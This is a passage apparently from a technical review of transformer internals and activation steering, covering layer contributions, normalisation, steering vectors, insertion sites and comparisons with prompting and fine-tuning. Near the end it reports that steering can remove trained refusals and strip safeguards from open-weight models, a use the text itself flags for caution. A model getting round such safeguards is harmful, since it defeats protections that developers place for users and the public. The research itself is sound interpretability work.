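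They also multiplied the feedforward output by a factor that they raised gradually from zero. The similarity to the intact word rose smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95 at normal strength. They conclude that this rules out a discrete lookup of stored memories, which seems too strong. Gradually scaling any vector will usually move the state gradually, however the sublayer computed that vector. The neuron-by-neuron sum is also already graded, since each neuron's vector has a continuous coefficient. The experiment is better evidence that later layers respond smoothly to the size of the update.

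The gate makes it difficult to trace how much of m_l is due to any one attention head. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by fixing the gate and the normalisation scale at their values from an ordinary run. The rest of the sublayer is then linear, so each head's contribution can pass through it separately. The contributions add up to the true output only approximately, because in a real run each contribution would change the gate values.

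The feedforward sublayer acts on each position separately. What it adds at token 5 can affect token 9 only if attention in a later layer copies it there. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that the last layer's feedforward outputs at earlier positions therefore have no effect on the prediction at the final position, since no attention comes after them.

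### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many of the largest recent models replace the single feedforward sublayer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router, usually one small matrix, scores the experts for each token. Only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their weighted sum:

m = Σ_e p_e(x) MLP_e(x), over the k selected experts

Here p_e is the weight that the router gives to expert e. The largest Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token. Some designs also include a shared expert that always runs.

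The sum m is still one vector of d numbers, added to the residual stream at the same point, so the update rule and the unrolled sum both hold. In the neuron-by-neuron formula, the neurons of the unselected experts contribute zero.

Expert routing matters for interventions because a tiny change in x can make the router switch from one expert to another, whereas an ordinary feedforward output changes continuously with x. The two experts have equal scores at the switch, so m jumps by their common weight times the difference between their outputs. Most of the measurements below come from models without experts, and it is unclear how well they apply to models with experts.

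### How much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds

Csordás and colleagues measured how large the sublayer outputs are and what they do to the stream, neither of which the formulas show. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. To measure size, they divided the length of each sublayer output by the length of the state it was added to, which gives ‖a_l‖ / ‖h_(l−1)‖ for attention and ‖m_l‖ / ‖h_(l−1) + a_l‖ for the feedforward sublayer.

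The relative contributions were fairly steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. They rose again only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions showed the same pattern. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, which would explain some decline, but steady growth would not produce a sudden drop near the middle.

They also measured the cosine between each sublayer's output and the stream. A value near zero means the sublayer adds something new, a negative value means it partly erases what is already in the stream, and a positive value means it strengthens what is there. In the first layer the cosine was near zero, which they attribute to attention gathering context from neighbouring tokens. It was mostly positive for a while after that, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive around the middle,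 at about the same depth as the drop in size.

Csordás and colleagues caution that "erasing" and "strengthening" may be too simple as descriptions, because models probably store many features in overlapping directions. They also note that if a sublayer erases or strengthens something while writing something new, the cosine between its output and the stream will show only the erasing or strengthening, since the new part is at right angles to the stream.

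### What happens when a layer is skipped

Size and direction are only indirect evidence of what a layer does, so Csordás and colleagues also removed layers one at a time. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with layer s skipped, so that h_s equaled h_(s−1). For every later layer, they measured how much its contribution changed, relative to its original length. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, since some layers may matter only occasionally.

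Skipping a layer changed the later layers' contributions considerably if it was in the first half of the model, and much less if it was in the second. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's output probabilities. Each late layer seems to help with the prediction in a way that depends little on the other late layers.

In the second version of the test, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference to later computations, except for a few layers at the very top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping early layers did. The updates that late layers make at one token are apparently of little use to the tokens that follow.

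Some decline with depth is unavoidable in this version. Later tokens can use a layer's output only through the attention sublayers above it, and there are fewer of these above higher layers. This alone can't explain the result, because a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer model still has almost 40 attention sublayers above it.

Other tests place the change at roughly the same depth. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the cosine changed sign. In another test, the researchers replaced a single token's state in Llama 3.1 8B with an average state. On an arithmetic problem, this disturbed the answer when done in the first half of the model but had minimal effect in the second half.

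Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probability distribution for the current token. They found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, either across the difficulty levels of a maths dataset or in questions that need several steps of reasoning. When they fitted linear maps from the states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the 14B model, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They think a deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. Deeper models still performed better in their comparison of 132 base models.

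The training setup may be part of the reason. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts design that reuses the same layers. These findings relied on inspecting a few examples by hand.

They describe the paper as a case study of Llama and Qwen models whose findings may not hold for others, and say that it does not explain how models solve hard problems without using more depth. The linear maps come from a single pair of models. Their own results also include a clear exception, Qwen 3 32B, whose early layers hardly built on one another's work at previous tokens. The model combined information from earlier tokens only from about layer 40 onward, much of it in a single layer, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones. Skipping a layer also gives later layers states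 they may never have received in training, so the tests may overstate how much some layers matter in normal use.

### Other models

Hu and colleagues repeated these measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. Across 12 models and three datasets, the average cosine turned positive between 56% and 75% of the way through the layers in 35 of 36 cases. The exception was a 7B maths model on GSM8K, at 43%. Model size, training for long reasoning and problem difficulty made no consistent difference.

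In these models, the change therefore tends to come somewhat after the middle, but its position also depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where the distance to the final prediction had halved, and in every case but one it was between 0.75 and 0.95 of the way through the model. They acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. "The second half" is a rough label, and the boundary needs to be measured for each model.

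*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skipping test to models trained on protein sequences and mostly found the same pattern, in which skipping early layers has large effects and skipping late layers has small ones. In one model, ESM3, skipping layers in the first half also had relatively small effects.

### Measuring the two sublayers separately

The relative contributions of attention and the feedforward sublayer vary from model to model. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) measured them in models that process both images and text. For text tokens in a Qwen2 model, attention contributed more in the early and middle layers, and the feedforward sublayer contributed far more in the late ones. In PaliGemma2-10B, attention contributed more throughout, with a peak in layers 25 to 30. This difference may be partly due to the sandwich norm in Gemma 2, which PaliGemma 2 builds on.

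Nishikawa and colleagues removed the outputs of one type of sublayer in every layer from a chosen layer to the top of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. The table gives some of their results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when". The rank is the new position of the token that was originally the most likely, so 1 means it is still the most likely. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

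| Removed from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without feedforward | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 13 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 13 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 21 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |

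Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of the final token depends more directly on the feedforward sublayers. The ranks support this only when the removal starts in the first few layers. From layer 7 upwards, removing the feedforward outputs worsens the rank about as little as removing attention does, and often less. The entropy column is better evidence for their view, because from layer 2 onwards the feedforward outputs affect the prediction's confidence much more than the attention outputs do.

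The depth after which removing attention had little effect also differed between tokens. Another test removed attention outputs at every position except the last one in the prompt, and measured the entropy of the predictions after "recognition" and "symbolic" in the same sentence. The entropy stayed within 1 of its normal value if the removal started at layer 11 or later for "recognition", but at layer 18 or later for "symbolic". The study is presented as exploratory. It covers one small model and shows detailed results for two prompts, and removing so many outputs at once can push the hidden states far from their usual range.

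Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured a different property, how varied the hidden states of a prompt are across its token positions. The measure is the effective rank of the covariance between positions:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4, and if one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1. In 14 models and on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the stack and then rose again.

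At this minimum, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4 per cent on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 10.6), and the feedforward sublayer lowered it by 6.6 per cent (1.7 to 12.9). Each sublayer's effect had the same sign in both models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all three datasets. The increase from attention is a little surprising, since averaging over positions might be expected to make their states more alike. A likely explanation is that each position attends to a different mixture of earlier tokens.

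The two effects nearly cancel, as they should at a minimum point, but the figures don't show what happens at other depths. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is easier to interpret than the one for Pythia, because Pythia's feedforward sublayers run in parallel with attention and never receive the state measured after attention.

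## What an added offset does, and why it is practical

The simplest activation intervention replaces a hidden state h_l with

h_l + c v

and lets the model carry on from there. The steering vector v is a list of d numbers fixed before the run, and the strength c sets how much of it to add. A negative c pushes the other way. Whoever runs the model also picks the layers and token positions.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, point out that one can add a vector at a chosen layer and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. The later layers do keep the same weights and formulas, but their outputs change because they receive a different input.

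### Where the vector comes from

Earlier methods used gradient descent to find a steering vector, in some cases a new one for every sentence. Activation Addition (ActAdd), which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needs no gradient descent. They take two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each, record the hidden states just before a chosen layer and subtract one set from the other, which gives one vector per token position. They multiply these vectors by a coefficient c and add them to the hidden states at the matching positions of the user's prompt.

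Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed a model's completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. In a test on GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent.

A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which followed later in 2023, averages over many pairs:

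v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the hidden states for an example of the behaviour and for its opposite. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the method to behaviours such as giving factual rather than made-up answers. They say that using hundreds of varied pairs reduces the noise in the vector. They add the same vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd changes only the few positions that line up with its contrast prompts.

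The examples don't need to be paired, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the two averages. The difference-in-means method takes any set of positive examples and any set of negative examples and subtracts their mean hidden states. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) credits 2023 work with showing that this difference can capture a direction that affects the output.

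Gradient descent can also find v by adjusting it, with the model's weights frozen, until the desired responses become more likely. Another source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into a large set of features and supplies a direction for each one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder.

### The toy model with an offset

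In the two-dimensional model from earlier, the state after layer 1 was (2, 1). Layer 2 added ReLU(x2 − 1) × (3, 0), which was zero because x2 was 1, so the output was still (2, 1).

Adding the offset (0, 1) after layer 1 changes the state to (2, 2), so layer 2 computes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and adds (3, 0). The output is (5, 2), a shift of (3, 1) from the output without the offset. The direct effect is the offset itself, (0, 1), which the residual stream carries unchanged to the output. The indirect effect is (3, 0), the change in what layer 2 adds. Here it is three times as long as the direct effect and at right angles to it.

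Other offsets at the same place give quite different results:

| Offset | State entering layer 2 | Layer 2 adds | Output | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | – | – |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (5, 2) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (2, 3) | (6, 0) | (8, 3) | (0, 2) | (6, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

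Reversing the sign of the offset does not reverse the result, since the neuron is already off and its output cannot go lower. The offset (1, 0) has no indirect effect because the neuron's output does not depend on the first coordinate.

For a real transformer, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, split the steered logits in the same way:

logits = W Norm(h_l + c v + R(c))

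W is the unembedding, and R(c) is the sum of everything the later sublayers add. The offset changes the final state directly by c v and indirectly by R(c) − R(0). The direct effect is known in advance, but the indirect effect depends on the prompt, and the only general way to find it is to run the model.

### What normalisation does to the offset

The toy model has no normalisation, but in a real pre-norm model the next sublayer receives a normalised copy of h + δ, where δ = c v is the added vector. With gains of 1, RMSNorm turns h into √d · h / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h.

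Split δ into a part δ∥ along h, with signed length p, and a part δ⊥ at right angles to h. If δ is short compared with h, the perpendicular part hardly affects the length, so ‖h + δ‖ ≈ ‖h‖ + p and

RMSNorm(h + δ) ≈ √d · (h + δ∥ + δ⊥) / (‖h‖ + p)

The vector h + δ∥ is h stretched to the length ‖h‖ + p. Dividing it by that length gives h / ‖h‖ again, exactly as without the offset. In the remaining term, p makes only a second-order difference, which leaves

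RMSNorm(h + δ) − RMSNorm(h) ≈ √d · δ⊥ / ‖h‖

To first order, normalisation removes the part of the offset parallel to h and divides the rest by the length of h. The learned gains then multiply each coordinate. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so it removes any part of the offset that is equal in all coordinates.

An offset of length 10 at right angles to the state turns a state of length 100 by arctan(10/100), or 5.7 degrees, but a state of length 500 by only 1.1 degrees. In Llama 3 8B, where normalised states have length 64 before the gains are applied, the sublayer's input moves by about 6.4 for the shorter state and 1.3 for the longer one.

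If the same offset has a parallel part of 6 and a perpendicular part of 8, adding it to the state of length 100 turns the state by arctan(8/106), or 4.3 degrees. Subtracting it turns the state by arctan(8/94), or 4.9 degrees. The difference between the two angles grows as the offset gets longer.

The approximation fails for long offsets. A perpendicular offset of the same length as the state turns the state by 45 degrees, and no perpendicular offset can turn it by more than 90. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the offset is present at every position, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone as c grows, so in the limit the prompt has no influence on them. This happens because the later sublayers receive normalised inputs, so their outputs stay bounded while c v keeps growing.

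The sublayers of a pre-norm model don't directly receive the length of the hidden state, so one would expect the state's direction to encode concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes did almost as well on normalised states as on the original ones, while probes given only the length performed close to chance.

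The length of the hidden state still affects text quality. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva turned every hidden state to a fixed cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction and varied only its length. States 20 per cent longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity in every repetition, and allowing a modest increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. They suggest that a longer state leaves more room for other information. In a pre-norm model, though, the next sublayer receives the same input whatever the length, so the extra length can act only by making later outputs change the state's direction less. It is unclear why this should make the text more fluent.

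### Relative strength

The strength c alone says little about how hard an intervention pushes. Turner and colleagues typically use values below 15, but these multiply a raw difference between hidden states, and its length depends on the prompts and the layer. The relative strength is more informative:

relative strength = ‖c v‖ / ‖h‖

In the example above, the relative strength is 0.1 for the state of length 100 and 0.02 for the state of length 500. An offset perpendicular to the state turns it by the arctangent of the relative strength, so a relative strength of 0.5 turns the state by about 27 degrees and a relative strength of 2 turns it by about 63 degrees.

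Raj (2026) uses a version with one value per layer in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Raj rescales the vectors for different behaviours at a layer to a common length, then divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered states at that layer. Raw values of c are not comparable across layers because residual-stream vectors get longer with depth. In GPT-2-XL, the relative strength of the same offset at layer 41 is only about a fifth of its relative strength at layer 5.

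Activation lengths also vary between tokens at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva found them fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but much more variable in most layers of Gemma. A constant offset therefore rotates some Gemma activations much further than others.

### Why the residual stream is a convenient place

Every hidden state in a model has the same width, so the same code can add a vector after layer 5 or layer 25. Vectors inside a layer differ in size. Llama 3 8B has 128 numbers per attention head and 14,336 in its feedforward sublayer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons chosen for an intervention may also belong to an expert that does not run for the current token. The same steering vector may not work at every layer, however, and Raj builds a separate one for each.

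Later layers also don't have to carry the offset forward to the output, because it stays in the residual sum unless something cancels or outweighs it.

Every later sublayer receives the added offset. An offset added after layer 16 of Llama 3 8B can influence any of the 32 remaining sublayers that respond to its direction. This is convenient for someone who knows which direction matters but not which heads or neurons use it, but it also makes the result hard to predict. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) notes that a change to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and feedforward outputs together. The study steers only the queries, because a single formula then gives the effect on the attention scores.

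### A steering vector as a bias

In many neural networks, a sublayer ends by adding a learned constant vector b, called a bias:

m_l = W_d(…) + b

Since m_l is added directly to the residual stream, adding c v to h_l at every position gives the same result as replacing b with b + c v. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this equivalence to describe steering as a special case of a weight update. Llama 3 has no bias here, but a program can add one. In a model with sandwich norm, the new bias has to come after the second normalisation, which would otherwise rescale it.

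In a blog post on CAA, Alex Turner concludes that steering adds no computation at run time, because it only changes a bias. This is exactly true if the model already has a bias there and the offset is constant and added at every position. CAA as published doesn't add the offset to the user's prompt, so the changed bias would have to take effect only when the answer begins. Even as a separate step, adding 4,096 numbers per token is negligible next to the billions of multiplications in the rest of the model.

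*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares adding a vector to the feedforward output with adding it after that output has joined the stream. A freely chosen constant vector gives the same sum in either place, but a vector computed from the current state does not, because the feedforward output alone may lack information that is present in the whole stream.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources, is closely related. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that the smallest correction, of rank 1, has the form ΔW = b aᵀ. For an input z, it adds the fixed vector b multiplied by a · z. (Here b is the direction LoRA learned, not the bias above.) So rank-1 LoRA on a matrix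 that writes to the stream is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. On the down projection of Llama 3 8B it would need 18,432 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a constant vector. At 16 bits per number, the constant vector takes up 8 kilobytes and the model about 16 gigabytes.

### Making it and undoing it

ActAdd needs two short forward passes and CAA needs a few hundred, and neither computes a gradient. Fine-tuning also needs backward passes, usually many. Steering takes a little more work than this comparison suggests, because someone still has to find a layer and a strength that work. Raj first tried every layer with strengths of −1 and +1, then nine strengths in each of nine neighbouring layers.

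Setting c to zero restores the original model exactly, since the weights never changed. The same copy of the model can serve several users at once with different offset strengths, or with no offset. Setting c to zero does not remove text the model has already written with the offset on, or the keys and values that attention stored for that text.

### What steering costs

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some loss of quality. They analyse a simplified model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and prove that for small c, steering raises its prediction error in proportion to c². The increase has no linear term because the error is already at its minimum without steering. In real models, prediction error measured on a million tokens of web text followed the same U-shaped curve around c = 0.

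An added vector can improve a model's predictions on the vector's topic, whatever its effect on the average over all text. With the wedding vector, GPT-2-XL predicted sentences about weddings better than before, and other sentences about as well.

Raj measured how much accuracy four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters lost on standard tests when CAA was used to change seven behaviours, including flattery (sycophancy) and refusal. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than a set allowance, then repeated the tests on new questions. The share of chosen settings that passed was 37.5 per cent with an allowance of one percentage point, 72.7 per cent with three points and 76.8 per cent with five.

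The one-point result is probably too pessimistic. A setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the allowance, and with 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, sampling error alone can be as large as a whole point. But some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. Vectors of the same length but with random directions had much weaker effects on behaviour, so direction matters as well as length.

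Steering can also fail on particular inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites 2024 work in which the same vector worked on some inputs but had little effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Two of the early studies favoured steering. Turner and colleagues compared ActAdd with a published prompting method for making the OPT model less toxic. Average toxicity was 0.134 without intervention, 0.112 with ActAdd and 0.200 with the prompt. However, OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was at a disadvantage. Rimsky and colleagues used Llama 2 Chat, which was trained to follow instructions, and reported that CAA had an effect even on top of a system prompt or fine-tuning.

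*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale and came to the opposite conclusion. It took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 chat models and tried to get each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5, and an answer with any zero gets zero.

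Prompting averaged 0.894, followed by the fine-tuning methods at 0.615 to 0.741. The best steering method, at 0.543, was ReFT-r1, which trains a vector to both detect a concept and produce it. Difference-in-means scored 0.239, and a vector trained only to produce the concept scored lowest, at 0.026. With every steering method, the model followed its instructions less well as the steering strength increased.

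Later work narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled sparse-autoencoder features more carefully and chose a strength for each one. With several of their datasets, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. They think prompting is a somewhat unfair standard, since the model was trained to follow prompts. But they call steering a form of controlled damage, which makes it less useful in production than in research.

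To study how prompting changes the hidden states, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same response with and without the steering instruction in the prompt and subtracted the hidden states. Seen this way, a prompt also adds a kind of offset, which the model itself computes at every token and layer. This offset was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas a constant vector has the same size at every token.

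They then trained vectors to reproduce these differences. The last three rows of the table are theirs, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues. All rows are for the concepts from layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
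| The same, with a vector at every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Strength adapted to each token, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Constant vectors can therefore perform almost as well as a good prompt, and better on the smaller model, if they are trained and added at every layer. But they lose most of the speed and simplicity of difference-in-means, which has the lowest score in the table for both models. Vectors that imitate prompting also need a prompt that already works.

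The results were worse on instructions about format. Gemma 2 9B complied 11.4 per cent of the time with no instruction, 13.4 per cent with a constant vector added at one layer, and 85.7 per cent with a prompt. Using the vector together with the prompt raised compliance to 91.5 per cent, with hardly any loss of coherence.

### Is a prompt enough?

In the 2026 blog post *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke argues that prompting already does most of what people want from steering. A prompt also changes the hidden states, and its wording gives very fine control. Anyone who wants shorter answers can ask for them. For more ambitious goals, the large AI companies can train the model, while most users reach the best models over the internet and have no access to the hidden states.

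One result in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) supports this view. The study trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then looked for the token whose probability the last-layer vector raised most at the start of the answer. Adding that token to the end of each prompt was enough to reproduce a substantial part of the gain.

Several readers replied to Goedecke that steering can change trained behaviour that prompts can't, especially the refusal of certain requests. One was antirez, the developer of DwarfStar 4, a program that runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash locally and has steering built in. He added that changing the weights to remove refusals can damage a model more than steering, which users can turn on only when needed. Goedecke accepted the point in a note added to the post. People can also use steering to remove safeguards from any model whose weights are public, which is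 a reason for caution.

More speculatively, Turner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be capable of eloquent mathematics, but that no prompt would bring it out because nothing in the training data combined the two. Adding a vector for each might bring it out. Goedecke doubts that this would work for something like general intelligence, because a vector for it might have to contain nearly as much information as the model's weights. Neither reports an experiment testing this.

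## Insertion points within a layer compared

A decoder layer has several places where a program can add an offset, and published methods use most of them. The table lists these places in the order the model reaches them, with the length of the vector at each one in Llama 3 8B.

| Site | Numbers per vector | What receives the offset first |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input, h_(l−1) | 4,096 | This layer's attention, and the stream |
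| Normalised attention input | 4,096 | Queries, keys and values, but not the stream |
| Query, key or value of one head | 128 | The attention weights (queries and keys) or the copied content (values) |
| Output of one head, r | 128 | The output projection |
| Attention output, a_l | 4,096 | The stream between the sublayers |
| Stream between the sublayers, h_(l−1) + a_l | 4,096 | The feedforward sublayer |
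| Feedforward output, m_l | 4,096 | The stream after the layer |
| Layer output, h_l | 4,096 | The next layer's attention |

If the offset is constant, several of these sites give exactly the same result.

### Which sites coincide

Let δ be a constant added vector. In a standard pre-norm layer, adding δ to the feedforward output gives

h_(l−1) + a_l + (m_l + δ) = h_l + δ

This is the layer output plus δ, and the layer output is also the next layer's input. Adding δ to the attention output gives

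h_(l−1) + (a_l + δ) = (h_(l−1) + a_l) + δ

so the feedforward sublayer receives the same state as with an offset between the sublayers. That leaves two distinct residual sites per layer, one before attention and one before the feedforward sublayer. A model with 32 layers has 65 of them, counting the final state.

The only difference between the two sites is whether this layer's attention receives the offset. If it does, the attention output changes from a_l to another vector at this position and possibly at later ones. In the two-dimensional toy model, attention in layer 2 adds nothing, so inserting the offset (0, 1) at either site gives the output (5, 2). The same offset gives only (2, 2) when added after layer 2, because no neurons remain to process it.

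Adding a constant vector u to one head's output has the same effect as adding W_O u to the residual stream between the sublayers, where W_O is that head's block of the output projection. Offsets on several heads of one layer add up, so together they are equivalent to a single constant offset at that point, restricted to the subspaces those heads can write to.

Values behave in the same way. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove that a constant added to a head's values at every position comes out of the head unchanged, because the attention weights sum to one:

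Σ_j A_ij (v_j + δ) = r_i + δ

This no longer holds if only some tokens get the offset, such as the answer tokens. The head's output then moves by δ times the share of attention that goes to those tokens.

Adding a constant δ to every key has no effect. It shifts all the scores for position i by q_i · δ / √128, and softmax gives the same output when every score shifts equally. Torop and colleagues leave rotary position embedding out of this derivation. With it, the result holds exactly only if δ is added after the rotation. If δ is added earlier, it is rotated by a different angle at each position, so the scores no longer shift equally.

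### When the equalities fail

In models with parallel sublayers, such as Pythia, each layer has only one distinct residual site. Neither sublayer receives the other's output, so adding δ to a_l, m_l or h_l gives the same sum.

Sandwich norm, as in Gemma 2, has the opposite effect, because Norm(m_l + δ) does not equal Norm(m_l) + δ. The second normalisation would almost entirely remove a short offset that points along m_l, whereas the same offset added to the stream would keep its full length. Adding a constant to a head's output or values is also no longer equivalent to adding a fixed vector between the sublayers, because the rescaling depends on the combined output of all the heads. The equalities still hold for an offset added after the second normalisation.

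The equivalences between insertion points fail in any model if the edit depends on its input. Suppose an edit adds g(x) to an activation x, and let m_l be the feedforward output and h_l the unedited layer output. Editing the feedforward output changes the layer output to h_l + g(m_l), while editing the layer output directly gives h_l + g(h_l). If g returns its input, the first edit doubles m_l and the second doubles the whole hidden state. Doubling the whole state makes no difference to the next sublayer of a pre-norm model, but doubling m_l alone usually does, because it changes the state's direction.

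### The argument for the layer output

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* makes the most detailed case for the layer output, and it rests on trained edits that depend on the input. The study asks which activation edits can imitate fine-tuning, starting with the gated feedforward sublayer. To first order, a small change Δx to the sublayer's input x changes its output by

W_d [φ′(W_g x) × (W_u x) × (W_g Δx) + φ(W_g x) × (W_u Δx)]

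where φ′ is the slope of φ. Small changes to the three weight matrices instead change the output by

W_d [φ′(W_g x) × (W_u x) × (ΔW_g x) + φ(W_g x) × (ΔW_u x)] + ΔW_d z

where z = φ(W_g x) × W_u x is the vector of neuron activations. The expressions in brackets have the same form, but the last term, ΔW_d z, has no counterpart in the formula for Δx. The researchers conclude that an edit after the sublayer can account for fine-tuning changes that an edit before it cannot.

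That conclusion is a little too strong. For any one input, Δx has as many components as the sublayer's output, so some choice of Δx would usually also produce the missing term. However, that Δx might have to be too large for the first-order approximation to hold, and a simple trained edit might not produce it for every input.

An intervention can edit either the feedforward output or the layer output. Fine-tuning also changes attention, and that change reaches h_l through the residual stream. The researchers therefore target the full difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states at each layer. In a small Llama model run on Winogrande, a pronoun-resolution test, they found that the feedforward output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the layer output. They infer that an edit after the feedforward sublayer covers at most 70 per cent of the change from fine-tuning.

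The measurement only weakly supports that inference because it gives the size of the feedforward output m_l, not how much fine-tuning changes it. A constant offset can also have any length at either site. A better reason to prefer the layer output is that m_l alone may lack information that an input-dependent edit needs. For example, if W_d is zero, m_l is always zero and any function of it is constant.

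The main theorem concerns what an edit loses by moving to the layer output. Let the columns of X be the feedforward outputs for a set of tokens, and the columns of Y the states between the sublayers for the same tokens. If A_p is a linear edit to the feedforward output, the best linear edit A to the layer output misses it by

min_A ‖A(X + Y) − A_p X‖² / ‖A_p X‖² = Σ_i w_i sin² θ_i

The weights w_i sum to one and give the share of the original edit along each of its principal directions. The angles θ_i measure how differently the original edit and the layer output arrange the same tokens relative to each other. The error is therefore small if tokens that receive similar edits also have similar layer outputs, and it approaches 1 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

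The theorem does not show that the angles are small in real models. It covers only linear edits in one layer at a time, and according to the paper, its link between steering and fine-tuning may not hold for large changes. When there are no more tokens than dimensions, the error is almost always zero, because a linear map can then fit any set of targets.

Another result in the paper shows a limitation of editing only the layer output. An edit there acts on the sum of the incoming stream and the feedforward output. If both lie along the same directions, a linear edit cannot strengthen one without the other, whereas a change to W_d can. The researchers therefore also trained LoRA and activation edits together, keeping their outputs orthogonal. This combination did not always beat a larger LoRA alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B scored 38.8 with the combination and 38.3 with the larger LoRA, but on Winogrande,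 Llama 3.2 1B scored 59.3 with the combination and 64.3 with the larger LoRA.

### How well the trained edits work

The method itself replaces h_l with

h_l + W_2 φ(W_1 h_l)

in every layer. W_1 reduces the hidden state to a few numbers, eight in the main tests, and W_2 turns them back into a full-width vector. The main tests leave out φ, so the edit is linear. On six reasoning benchmarks and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The edits contained about 0.04 per cent as many parameters as the model, and half that share for the largest one.

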